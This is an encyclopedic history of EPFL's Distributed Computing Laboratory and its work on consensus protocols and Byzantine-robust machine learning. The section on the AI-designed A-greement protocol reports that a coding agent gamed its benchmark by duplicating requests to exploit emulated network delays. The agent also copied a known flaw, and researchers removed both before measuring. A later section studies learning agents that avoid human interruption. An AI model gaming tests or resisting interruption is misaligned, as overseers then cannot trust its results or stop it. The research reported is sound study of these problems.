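# Rachid Guerraoui's Distributed Computing Laboratory at EPFL: history and members

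## What is the laboratory, and what is its work on distributed computing?

The Distributed Computing Laboratory (DCL) is a research group at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Rachid Guerraoui, a computer scientist born in Rabat in 1967, runs it. The group studies distributed computing, or how to make many computers do one job together over a network even though some will break down and an attacker may control a few. It became known for algorithms that let such machines agree with each other, and in the mid-2010s it began to apply the same idea to machine learning.

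The lab has 10 to 20 doctoral students, postdocs and interns, according to Academia Europaea's May 2025 profile, *Rachid Guerraoui*. In November 2025, EPFL's *Team* page listed fifteen people: Guerraoui, eight doctoral students, four postdocs and scientists, a systems manager and an administrative assistant. EPFL's staff page, *Rachid Guerraoui*, lists 42 past doctoral students, from Assia Doudou, who graduated in 2000, to five who graduated in 2025.

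Guerraoui received his doctorate from the University of Orsay, near Paris, in 1992. According to Academia Europaea, he was a lecturer at EPFL from 1992 to 1998, then spent a year at Hewlett-Packard's research labs in Palo Alto. He has been a professor at EPFL since 1999 and a full professor since 2007. He spent 2005–06 at MIT, and in 2018–19 he held a one-year chair at the Collège de France in Paris, where he gave public lectures on distributed algorithms. The lab probably dates from his appointment in 1999, since Doudou received a doctorate only a year later.

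For much of its history the group was called the Distributed Programming Laboratory, or LPD after the French. EPFL still used that name in *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, a news item from December 2017. The new name appears in Collège de France's *Algorithmes*, a press release of 8 October 2018, which names Guerraoui as head of the "Laboratoire de calcul distribué (DCL)". The change therefore seems to fall in those ten months, unless both names were in use at the same time. The lab's GitHub account still has the old initials, although EPFL describes the group there as the Distributed Computing Lab.

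### Agreement among machines that fail

If a bank keeps its accounts on one computer, the bank stops when that computer fails. It can keep copies on several machines instead, but every copy must then apply the same payments in the same order, or the copies will no longer match. Computer scientists call this arrangement state machine replication. Choosing the next payment requires consensus, in which each machine may propose a value and all the working machines must agree on the same one even if some of the others fail. Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Consensus Research?*, list databases, storage systems, cloud services and blockchains among the uses of state machine replication.

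The difficulty of consensus depends on how machines fail. A crashed machine only stops sending messages, while a Byzantine machine may do anything, including send contradictory messages to different neighbours. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. A Byzantine fault-tolerant (BFT) protocol keeps a service correct despite Byzantine machines. In a 2025 interview with ACM, the main professional society for computer scientists, Guerraoui gave hacked computers as his example and described the goal as "the illusion of an immortal single machine".

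Classical BFT protocols require n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the number of machines and f is the largest number that may be Byzantine. Tolerating one Byzantine machine therefore takes four machines in total.

To see why, take four machines, A, B, C and D, where D is the traitor but the others cannot identify it. Two payments, X and Y, would spend the same money, so only one can go through. The machines cannot wait for all four votes, because D might never vote, and on a network with unpredictable delays a silent machine looks just like a slow one. Three votes therefore have to be enough. Suppose A accepts X on the votes of A, B and D. For C to accept Y, it would need three votes for Y. Any two groups of three out of the four machines share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. An honest machine votes for only one of the two payments, so C cannot get three votes for Y, whatever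 D sends.

Without B, there are three machines, and each can wait for only two votes. Two groups of two may have only one machine in common, and that machine may be D. If D votes for X in its message to A and for Y in its message to C, then A has two votes for X, C has two votes for Y, and the same money is spent twice.

The general count goes the same way. A machine can wait for n − f votes. Two groups of that size share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f machines, of which f may be Byzantine. For one honest machine to remain in the overlap, n − 2f must be greater than f, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1. If machines only crash, nobody votes twice, so one shared machine is enough and n = 2f + 1 will do. (With a known limit on network delays, digital signatures allow smaller numbers than 3f + 1.)

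### "The Next 700 BFT Protocols"

Besides counting votes, which is the easy part, a real BFT protocol must cope with a leader that fails halfway through a vote and with lost or forged messages. Its code runs to many thousands of lines. By 2010 there were several such protocols, each fast under its own conditions. Guerraoui responded with "The Next 700 BFT Protocols", a paper he wrote with his students Marko Vukolić (doctorate 2008) and Nikola Knežević (2012) and the French researcher Vivien Quéma. Guerraoui lists it in *Prof. Rachid GUERRAOUI* as a best paper of the 2010 EuroSys conference.

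The paper's building block is a small protocol that has to complete requests only under stated conditions, for instance that no machine is faulty and that clients do not interfere with each other. If the conditions fail, it stops and gives the client a record of the requests so far, which a Byzantine machine cannot forge. The client passes this record to the next protocol, which continues from there. Because every block preserves the order of requests even when it stops, a designer can prove each one correct separately and then combine them.

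The paper's main example, Aliph, has three blocks:

- In the first, the client sends its request to all 3f + 1 machines and is done after one round trip if all the replies match.
- When several clients collide, Aliph switches to a block in which the machines form a line and pass each request from head to tail. This takes longer per request but gets more requests through.
- When a machine fails, an older and well-tested BFT protocol takes over for a while, after which Aliph tries the fast block again.

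In the evaluation, Aliph had up to 30% lower latency (how long a client waits) and up to 360% higher throughput (requests completed per second) than earlier protocols, and each new block took less than a quarter of the usual code. These performance gains are best cases. The fast block needs matching replies from every machine, so a single Byzantine machine can make it fail at any time, and the system then runs at the speed of its fallback. Guerraoui told ACM in 2025 that there is no "one-size-fits-all" protocol, and that small changes to a trusted protocol can produce others that each do best in particular conditions.

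### Gossip, shared memory and payments

The lab has also worked on gossip broadcast, in which a machine sends a message to a few others at random, each of these does the same, and after a few rounds nearly every machine has it. Patrick Eugster, who graduated in 2001, worked with Guerraoui, Anne-Marie Kermarrec and others on a version for networks so large that no machine can keep a full list of members. Each machine keeps only a partial list, which may be out of date. Their paper, "Lightweight probabilistic broadcast", won a test-of-time award in 2025.

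Transactional memory concerns processors inside one computer. The programmer marks a stretch of code as a transaction, and the system either runs it as if nothing else touched the shared data or cancels it, discarding its changes, and starts again. Michał Kapałka, who graduated in 2010, and Guerraoui worked out what it means for such a system to be correct. Their condition, opacity, requires every transaction to read only consistent data, even if the system will later cancel it. Otherwise, a transaction could crash the program before the system cancels it. For example, suppose a program always keeps x and y different, and a transaction computes 1/(x − y). If it reads an old x and a new y, the two may be equal, and the division by zero crashes the program.

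Meanwhile, the lab continued to work on Byzantine agreement. In *Fast Byzantine Agreement*, Braud-Santoni, Guerraoui and Huc (2013) gave the first randomised algorithm whose running time and communication both grow only with a power of the logarithm of n. Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019) then studied digital money. Bitcoin puts all payments into one common order, which is a consensus problem. But if each account has a single owner, only that owner's payments can conflict with each other, so it is enough to stop the owner from showing different payments to different machines. Byzantine reliable broadcast does this by ensuring that either all honest machines receive the same message from a sender or none receives any, which is easier than consensus. An account with several owners still needs consensus, but only among those owners. EPFL (2019) presented the resulting payment system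 as a nearly zero-energy alternative to bitcoin.

### An AI agent designs a consensus protocol

In October 2026 the lab returned to plain consensus with A-greement, a protocol that an AI agent had designed and programmed. Clément Burgelin, one of the lab's doctoral students, published it with Guerraoui, Kermarrec and five others at EPFL. They know of no earlier consensus protocol from a language-model agent. A-greement serves a simple database with copies in distant data centres, where latency matters most. Ideally a read would need only one nearby copy, and a write one round trip to a majority of copies.

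On its own, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the GPT-6.1 Sol model, only reached a mean latency of 180 milliseconds after 20 rounds, compared with 196 for SwiftPaxos, the human-made protocol whose code it started from. So Burgelin and colleagues built a set of tools around Codex and called it AI-greement. It includes notes on 22 papers about consensus protocols, which the researchers checked by hand, a code skeleton that leaves only the protocol's own logic for the agent to write, and a library for Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agent again had 20 rounds, and in each it looked for a bottleneck and a way to remove it. It dropped ten of its ideas before building them. The process took about 24 hours and cost an estimated $198.69, with 91% of the tokens going into the final proof. It is hard to tell how much the tools contributed, because Codex on its own had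 also worked without the code of Bodega, one of the protocols on which A-greement builds. The researchers do not present the trial as a controlled comparison.

Most of A-greement's parts come from earlier work, but the way it combines them is new. Certain copies can answer reads on their own while they hold a lease, a permission that expires. A write can't finish until every copy holding a lease on that data has accepted it, since otherwise a read could miss the write. For popular data, a copy near the readers can delay its own vote until all the others are in, and keep serving the old value in the meantime. For data that clients rarely access, writes bypass the leader and go directly to a fixed majority.

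The researchers tested A-greement on an emulated network and averaged the results over six deployments with five or nine copies. When half of the requests were writes, its mean latency was 12.2% lower than that of SwiftPaxos, the fastest rival. When 5% were writes, its mean latency was 33.3% lower than that of Bodega, the fastest rival in that test. On reads alone, A-greement and Bodega were about equally fast.

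The 12.2% improvement in average latency came from reads, which made up half the load. A-greement's reads took 56.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 115.0 for SwiftPaxos, but its writes were about a quarter slower, at 145.4 milliseconds compared with 115.2. Its 99th percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, was also 13.8% higher. SwiftPaxos is therefore the better choice when users mostly wait for writes. ICTjournal's *A l’EPFL, un agent IA fait progresser l’informatique distribuée* (2026) gives a single figure, a fall from 90 to 62 milliseconds, that doesn't show these differences, though the article also reports gains by type of load.

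While writing Lean proofs for older protocols, the agent also found four previously unreported flaws. Two are in EPaxos Revisited, where shortcuts let two copies carry out conflicting commands in opposite orders. The other two are in Bodega. With one optional shortcut, a client can read a new value from one copy and then find no value at the leader. And if a client repeats a write because the reply is late, the write may take effect twice.

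The proof for A-greement itself covers safety, which here means that clients only get answers that a single correct machine could have given. It does not cover liveness, the guarantee that requests eventually finish. The only evidence for liveness comes from crash tests, in which throughput recovered to 90% of its earlier level within about three seconds. Lean checks a model of the protocol rather than the code, so a person has to make sure that the two match. A-greement is also not a BFT protocol. It runs on 2f + 1 machines and tolerates only crashes, so by the count above, one hacked machine could break it.

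Burgelin and colleagues argue that consensus research is not over, and their best evidence is a trick the agent came up with. The emulated network gave every message its own random delay, so the agent sent each request twice to the same machine, over two connections, and used whichever copy arrived first. This lowered latency in the benchmark but would do almost nothing on a real network, and a hidden test set with the same model of delays would not have exposed it. The agent had also copied one of Bodega's flaws into A-greement. The researchers removed both the trick and the flaw before the final measurements. They conclude that experts have to set the goals and the fault model, watch the search while it runs, and review the results afterwards. The case for reviewing the results is strong. The case that new ideas will have to come from people is weaker, because it rests mainly on this one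 search having recombined known mechanisms. Guerraoui told ICTjournal that a few basic AI subscriptions had been enough for the work, and the team plans to try the same approach on other basic problems of distributed computing.

### Training a model on many machines

Machine learning has its own version of the Byzantine problem, because engineers often split the training of a model over many machines. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are numbers, and a gradient is a list of numbers used to work out how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. In the usual set-up, a server sends the current parameters θ to n workers. Worker i computes a gradient gᵢ from its own share of the data and sends it back. The server averages the gradients and updates the parameters to θ − γ(g₁ + … + gₙ)/n, where γ is a small step size. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times. A Byzantine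 worker that knows the other gradients can turn the average into any list u it likes by sending n·u minus the sum of the others. Guerraoui wrote in his 2018 text for the Collège de France that one machine with extravagant values makes the whole result useless. Voting as in a BFT protocol does not solve this directly, because honest workers hold different data and send different gradients, so there is no single correct value to vote on. The server needs to replace the average with another aggregation rule, such as Krum, which Guerraoui and his colleagues proposed.

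## How did the laboratory turn to machine learning?

The lab began its work on machine learning by studying failures inside neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers, and each neuron sends a number to the neurons in the next layer. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, then one of Guerraoui's doctoral students, treated each neuron as a small machine that could fail on its own. He and Guerraoui prepared a first version of this work for a workshop in 2016. The group then studied the failure of whole workers in distributed training.

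### Failing neurons

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, asked how many neurons a trained network can lose, without retraining, before its answers become too inaccurate. They treated a crashed neuron as sending 0 and allowed a Byzantine neuron to send any number.

In a one-layer network, each neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the network multiplies by a weight and adds to the result. Losing a neuron therefore shifts the result by at most the size of its weight. If the network is normally within ε′ of the right answer and its users can accept an error of ε, it can lose (ε − ε′)/w neurons, where w is the largest weight. With ε′ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and w = 0.01, it can lose four. But a single Byzantine neuron can ruin any network if it can send arbitrarily large numbers, so El Mhamdi and Guerraoui had to assume a cap on the signal, which they justified by the limited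 capacity of real synapses.

In a follow-up, *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) acknowledged that these worst-case bounds can be too pessimistic and estimated the effect of average failures instead. The results had limited practical use because most neural networks run as software on ordinary computers, where the whole machine fails rather than a single neuron. They apply better to brain-like chips, in which each neuron is a physical part.

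### Interrupting agents that learn together

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. People sometimes need to stop it, but if being stopped reduces its reward, the agent may learn to avoid it. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford defined safe interruptibility for a single agent. Roughly, the agent should end up behaving as it would have if nobody had ever interrupted it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and their EPFL colleagues Hadrien Hendrikx and Alexandre Maurer, extended the idea to groups of agents.

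Their example has two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. The cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. When snow falls and Adam really needs to brake, he doesn't dare. Bob's car learned to tailgate from interruptions to Adam's car, so making each car safe separately isn't enough.

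The new definition has two conditions. The agents must keep trying every action in every situation, even as interruptions become almost certain. And what an agent learns from one step, given the situation, the action and the current estimates, must not depend on how likely interruptions are. The paper applies this to agents that keep a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation, and proves three main results:

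- If every agent sees what all the others do, a standard method called Q-learning satisfies the definition. Each agent learns the value of a combination of actions, and it makes no difference whether a person or an agent chose them.
- If each agent sees only its own actions, Q-learning can fail even in a tiny game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Suppose interruptions force the second agent to choose 1. The first agent then finds that 0 rarely pays, and how rarely depends on how often people interrupt the second.
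- If every agent gets a signal whenever someone interrupts any of them, the agents can throw away what they saw in that step, and the definition holds again.

Throwing away data can mislead a learner. If interruptions came only after the agents reached a certain place, deleting the interrupted steps would make that place look unreachable. The proof avoids this problem because, in the paper's model, an interruption depends on the situation before the action, not on its outcome.

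The definition protects the way agents learn, but it doesn't ensure that they learn something good. Interruptions can still bias a group towards one of several stable outcomes, because they make some situations more common than others. The proofs also cover only finite tables, and El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks for later work. They connected the problem to the lab's older work by noting that a safely interruptible system can learn even under a "Byzantine operator", someone who interrupts it in the worst possible way.

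### Krum

In March 2017, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* proposed a rule called Krum, the lab's best-known result in machine learning. Peva Blanchard, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Julien Stainer wrote the paper and named the rule after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. *Brief Announcement*, a short version from July 2017, lists a Swiss grant on robustness in biological distributed algorithms as El Mhamdi's funding.

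Replication, the lab's usual remedy, required too much computation here. Several machines would have to compute the same gradient and compare results, when engineers had wanted to divide the work among them. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, his slides from about 2019, El Mhamdi accepted replication only for the server, so the lab needed a better aggregation rule to deal with the workers.

Suppose a model has one parameter and five workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 100. The last worker is Byzantine. The average is 104.3/5 = 20.86, about twenty times too large. Fixed weights don't help, since a Byzantine worker with any weight above zero can send a number large enough to distort the weighted average.

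A natural alternative is to pick the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This works against one Byzantine worker, but two can defeat it by working together. Suppose five honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, one Byzantine worker sends 100, and the other sends 17.6. The average of all seven is then about 17.6. The gradient closest to the average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks 17.6.

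Krum ignores the far-away gradients. It gives each gradient a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to only its n − f − 2 nearest others, and picks the gradient with the lowest score. In the example with five workers and f = 1, each score uses two neighbours:

| Gradient | Two nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
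| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 (or 1.3) | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.3 and 1.1 | about 19,523 |

Krum picks 1.0. With many parameters the procedure is the same, except that the distances are between long lists of numbers.

The rule requires n ≥ 2f + 3 workers. Up to f of a gradient's n − f − 2 nearest neighbors may be Byzantine, so n − f − 2 must exceed f to guarantee that at least one is honest. For f = 1, the rule needs at least five workers.

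Krum may pick a Byzantine gradient, but only if its score is no higher than any honest gradient's. The proof uses the fact that this score includes the distance to at least one honest gradient, so a low score keeps the choice close to the honest group. Byzantine workers can't weaken this guarantee by driving up the honest scores. Each honest gradient's score leaves out the f + 1 farthest gradients, at least one of which is honest, so any Byzantine gradient it includes is no farther away than that honest one. The error therefore depends only on how far apart the honest gradients are. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether fewer workers would be enough.

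Krum was also fast enough to use on models with millions of parameters, because its computing time grows roughly with n²d, where d is the number of dimensions. An earlier algorithm for agreeing on a point in space took time on the order of nᵈ, which is practical for robots choosing a meeting place but not for models that large.

The guarantee is fairly weak. The gradient Krum chooses points, on average, within 90 degrees of the true gradient, as long as the random differences between honest workers' gradients are small compared with the true gradient. Near the end of training, the true gradient shrinks but these differences may not, so the proof shows only that the model reaches a region where the error is almost flat. The proof also assumes that all honest workers draw their data from the same source, an assumption the lab dropped in its later work on data heterogeneity.

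A NIPS reviewer of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) objected that Krum was far less accurate than averaging when there was no attack, and became useful only when a third of the workers were Byzantine. The objection was fair, because averaging many honest gradients cancels some of their noise, while Krum uses one gradient and discards the rest. The paper already suggested a variant, Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best gradients. Two years later, the lab proved that averaging up to n − f − 2 of them is safe in the same sense as Krum.

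### Bulyan and the problem of many parameters

In 2018 the lab found a more serious weakness in its own rule. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that training can converge, as the Krum proof guarantees, and still produce a bad model. Sébastien Rouault, who was new to this line of work, became one of its main contributors.

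The weakness comes from measuring a single distance over all the parameters. Suppose honest gradients typically differ by about 1 in each of a million entries. The distance between two of them is then √1,000,000 = 1,000. A Byzantine worker that has access to the honest gradients can send their average with 600 added to one entry. This vector is at most about 930 away from each honest gradient, closer than the honest gradients are to each other, so Krum picks it. One parameter then moves hundreds of times too far, and the attacker can repeat this in every round.

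Their remedy, Bulyan, also checks each parameter separately. The server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen gradient each time, until it has n − 2f gradients. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the chosen entries and averages the n − 4f entries closest to it. With seven workers and f = 1, it chooses five gradients. If their entries for some parameter are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 600, the median is 1.1 and the server averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the 600 has no effect. According to El Mhamdi's slides, Bulyan reduces the attacker's leeway by a factor of √d, which is a thousand for a model with a million parameters.

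Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3 workers in total, where f is the number of Byzantine workers. It leaves out 2f gradients, but those it keeps may still include all f Byzantine ones, so it needs many honest workers to outnumber them. Tolerating ten Byzantine workers takes 43 workers in total, compared with 23 for Krum.

### Late messages and a working system

With Krum and Bulyan, the server waits for the workers in every round, so a few slow phones can hold up everyone else. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, built Kardam, which can update the model as soon as one gradient arrives. Georgios Damaskinos and his co-authors named it after Krum's predecessor as khan. A server with only one new gradient has no others from the same round to compare it with, so Kardam uses the past:

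- It divides the change in the gradient by the change in the model since the last update. Workers report similar ratios of their own, and the server rejects a gradient whose ratio is above the level that separates the lowest n − f reports from the highest f.
- It limits how often workers can contribute. No group of f workers may supply more than f of the last 2f + 1 accepted gradients, so at least f + 1 of them come from honest workers.
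- It gives less weight to a gradient if the worker computed it on an old version of the model.

Some limit on how often a worker contributes is unavoidable. Damaskinos and colleagues proved that no method tolerates even one Byzantine worker if messages can take arbitrarily long and one worker can supply any number of updates in a row, because the Byzantine worker could be faster than everyone else. Kardam works when less than a third of the workers are Byzantine, but it loses some honest work. With twelve workers and f = 3, its first filter rejects a quarter of the gradients even when all the workers are honest. El Mhamdi said in his slides that the limit on contributions was probably still too strict.

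In 2019, *AggregaThor*, by Damaskinos, El Mhamdi, Arsany Guirguis, Rouault and colleagues, added the group's aggregation rules Multi-Krum and Bulyan to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. TensorFlow let any machine in the cluster run code on any other, so a Byzantine worker could bypass the aggregation rule and overwrite the model's parameters. AggregaThor included a patch to prevent this.

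Without an attack, AggregaThor's overhead compared with ordinary TensorFlow was 19% with Multi-Krum and 43% with Bulyan. Because these robust rules can tolerate some garbled gradients, AggregaThor could use a faster network protocol that sometimes loses data. On a congested network, this made it six times faster than ordinary TensorFlow. The server still had to be trustworthy, though an operator could replicate it with a BFT protocol.

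### Small errors and momentum

Bulyan protects against a large error in one parameter. In February 2019, *A Little Is Enough*, a paper by researchers outside the laboratory, showed that small errors in many parameters could defeat both Krum and Bulyan. The Byzantine workers coordinate to shift their gradients in the same way, by an amount within the normal spread of honest gradients. Neither the distances between gradients nor any single entry looks unusual, but the shifts add up over many rounds.

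El Mhamdi first replied in his slides that the lab had tried the attack and Bulyan had still converged, with the same accuracy as without the attack. The slides give too little detail to judge this claim. He also notes in them that experiments can prove a method vulnerable but can't prove it resilient, a limit that applies to the lab's own test as well.

The lab's fuller solution was to reduce the noise that conceals such errors. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault published this method in "Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent" at the ICLR conference in 2021. Momentum is a running average of past gradients, for example 0.9 times the old average plus 0.1 times the new gradient. Engineers often compute it at the server after aggregation, when a bad gradient may already have got through. In the lab's method, each worker computes its own momentum and sends that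 to the server instead of its gradient.

Random errors in a worker's gradients partly cancel over time. With the weights above, less than a quarter of the noise remains if the true gradient hardly changes. The honest workers' messages move closer together, so a shift that used to fit inside their spread may now stand out. But momentum doesn't remove lasting differences, such as those between workers that hold different kinds of data.

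El Mhamdi and Rouault both wrote doctoral theses on this line of research. Most of El Mhamdi's thesis is about Krum, Bulyan and Kardam, and he returns to failing neurons in a shorter second part.

### Was Krum the first?

*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the Krum paper, called Krum "the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed SGD". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is training with gradients from random samples of the data. One NIPS reviewer also knew of no earlier paper with this view of fault tolerance.

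Jiashi Feng, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor studied Byzantine machines in learning in 2014. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2014 method as combining the machines' estimates only once, using a form of median. The machines don't exchange gradients repeatedly, so the method isn't distributed SGD, but it is Byzantine machine learning three years before Krum. The March 2017 preprint on Krum does not cite this work, but it credits Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya, who in 2016 had handled Byzantine machines in optimisation with a single parameter.

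*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) came closer to Krum. The server divides the gradients into groups, averages each group, and takes the point with the smallest total distance to those averages. This works even if almost half of the workers are Byzantine, which is about the same proportion Krum tolerates when there are many workers. However, each worker uses all its data in every round, and the proof requires an error surface shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks generally don't have. Krum's proof allows more complicated surfaces.

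Yin and colleagues published a year after the Krum preprint, so their work doesn't affect its priority, but they addressed a question it had left out, which was how accurate a robust method can be with limited data. If n machines hold k data points each and a share α of the machines is Byzantine, the error can't be lower than about α/√k + 1/√(kn), even for bowl-shaped problems. They showed that a simple method achieves this by dropping the highest and lowest entries for each parameter and averaging the rest. With 100 machines, 10,000 data points on each and one Byzantine machine, the formula gives 0.0011, leaving out constants. The guarantee of Chen and colleagues gives 0.002, and that of Feng, Xu and Mannor gives 0.01. Krum has no comparable figure because its proof assumes an unlimited supply of fresh data.

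The lab's claim is therefore correct if taken literally, as a claim about a proof for distributed SGD with many parameters. Krum should not be credited with starting Byzantine machine learning as a whole, and the lab itself has not always given it that credit. In the Bulyan paper, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault grouped Krum with the work of Su and of Chen and colleagues as the first defences.

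## What did the later members add to robust machine learning?

By 2022 the lab had several aggregation rules, but each needed its own proof, and most of the proofs assumed that honest workers hold similar data. Newer members found a common proof for many rules and then dropped that assumption. In April 2025, ACM described two of them, Nirupam Gupta and Rafael Pinot, as former postdocs. Sadegh Farhadkhani and John Stephan were at the lab by 2022, and Youssef Allouah and Geovani Rizk by 2023. Allouah was a doctoral student, according to his Netys conference biography. Lê Nguyên Hoang had published with the lab since at least 2020 and still gave EPFL as his address in early 2022.

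### One condition for many aggregation rules

The proofs for Krum and the other rules rested on different assumptions, so it was hard to compare them. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, proposed a single condition that researchers can check for any rule without analysing the training itself. A rule F satisfies it if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

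‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − average of S‖ ≤ λ × (largest distance between two members of S).

Any group could be the honest one, so the condition has to hold for every group. The number λ limits how far the rule's output can be from the group's average, relative to the group's spread, and a smaller λ is better. Take the gradients 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 100 again, where 100 is Byzantine. The honest ones average 1.075 and differ by at most 0.4. Krum's choice, 1.0, is off by 0.075, about a fifth of that spread. The plain average is off by almost 20, and a larger false value would increase the error, so no λ works for averaging.

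Farhadkhani and colleagues derived a λ for six rules. With 25 workers, f = 5 and a large model, their formulas give:

| Rule | What the server does | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum diameter averaging | Averages the n − f gradients that lie closest together | 0.50 |
| Geometric median | Takes the point with the smallest total distance to all gradients | 2.03 |
| Krum (a variant) | Picks the gradient closest to its nearest others | 2.15 |
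| Trimmed mean | Drops the f highest and f lowest entries for each parameter and averages the rest | 2.24 |
| Mean around median | Averages the n − f entries closest to the median for each parameter | 4.47 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the median for each parameter | 5.59 |

No rule can have a λ below f/(n − f), which is 0.25 here. Minimum diameter averaging comes closest, but the server has to check every possible group of n − f workers. With 100 workers and f = 10, there are about 17 trillion groups.

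The lab had already shown in experiments that it helps for workers to send their momentum instead of their gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues then proved that with momentum and any of the six rules, training gets as close as desired to a point where the error is flat, if it runs long enough and fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. The proof has to balance two effects, because momentum brings the honest workers' messages closer together but makes them lag behind the true gradient.

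They tested the method on three standard sets of small images, with four attacks and 7,560 training runs. With five Byzantine workers and strong momentum, training with the six rules was about as accurate as training without an attack. Without momentum, some attacks, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*, did serious damage. Momentum alone wasn't enough, because a rule that fails the condition did as badly with momentum as without it on one of the image sets.

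### When honest workers disagree

The proof covered only workers that draw their data from the same source. A children's hospital and a veterans' hospital would send different gradients, and a rule that drops outliers may drop a gradient from an honest worker.

Suppose ten hospitals each send a number to a server, and at most two of them are Byzantine. Eight send 0 and two send 10. If the two that sent 10 are Byzantine, the honest average is 0. But they may be honest hospitals with unusual patients, while two of the other eight are Byzantine and copy the common answer. The honest average is then 20/8 = 2.5. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is off by at least 1.25 in one of them.

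The damage therefore depends on how much honest workers disagree. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity*, measured this with two numbers, G and B. If gᵢ is the gradient of honest worker i on all its data, and ḡ is the average over the honest workers, they require that

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖².

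G covers the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and B lets the disagreement grow with the average gradient. Earlier work had mostly used G alone, which fails even for fitting a straight line. For example, two workers may have gradients θ and 0, where θ is the model's parameter. Their average squared distance from the mean is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. But the average gradient is θ/2, so B = 1 and G = 0 describe the case exactly.

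Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a useful result once the Byzantine share reaches 1/(2 + B²), the breakdown point:

| B | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine workers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 16 |
| 3 | 1/11 | 9 |

The proof resembles the hospital example, but adds that most workers have data that barely favours one model over another. A small group whose data strongly favours one model therefore determines which model is best, and the server can't tell whether that group is honest. A larger B allows the majority's data to distinguish even less between models and the small group's preferred model to be further away.

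Even below the breakdown point, some error is unavoidable, and it is proportional to G² × f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With 100 workers and B = 1, the fraction is 10/70 for ten Byzantine workers and 30/10 for thirty, so tripling the number of Byzantine workers multiplies the unavoidable error by 21.

In a test on handwritten digits, each of ten honest workers held images of only one digit. Krum and three other rules failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, although the limit in the older theory was half. The new formula explains why the limit can be lower, but is hard to use for predictions because Allouah and colleagues could estimate G and B only roughly.

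Existing rules also fall short of the theoretical limit. Later papers rate a rule by κ, the worst-case ratio of its squared error to the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean. Robust gradient descent has a guarantee if κB² is below 1. The lowest possible κ is f/(n − 2f), which would give exactly the breakdown point above.

In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) bounded κ for Krum and its variant Multi-Krum. The four authors, including El Mhamdi, did the work at École Polytechnique in France and at EPFL. With 100 workers and f = 10, their formulas put κ between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum, while the lowest possible value is 0.125. Because the two ranges overlap, the formulas don't yet prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case, although it usually is in experiments. An ideal rule would have a guarantee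 for any B² below 8. Multi-Krum's proven guarantee stops at about 0.4, and no proof could raise that above 2.

Bareilles and colleagues call theirs the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which is true for κ, though the lab had proved a weaker property in 2019. In 2023, Allouah, Farhadkhani and others at the lab published another way to narrow the gap, called nearest-neighbour mixing. Before aggregating the gradients, the server replaces each one with the average of the n − f gradients nearest to it. This brings several rules, including Krum, within a constant factor of the lowest possible κ.

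### Poisoned data and false gradients

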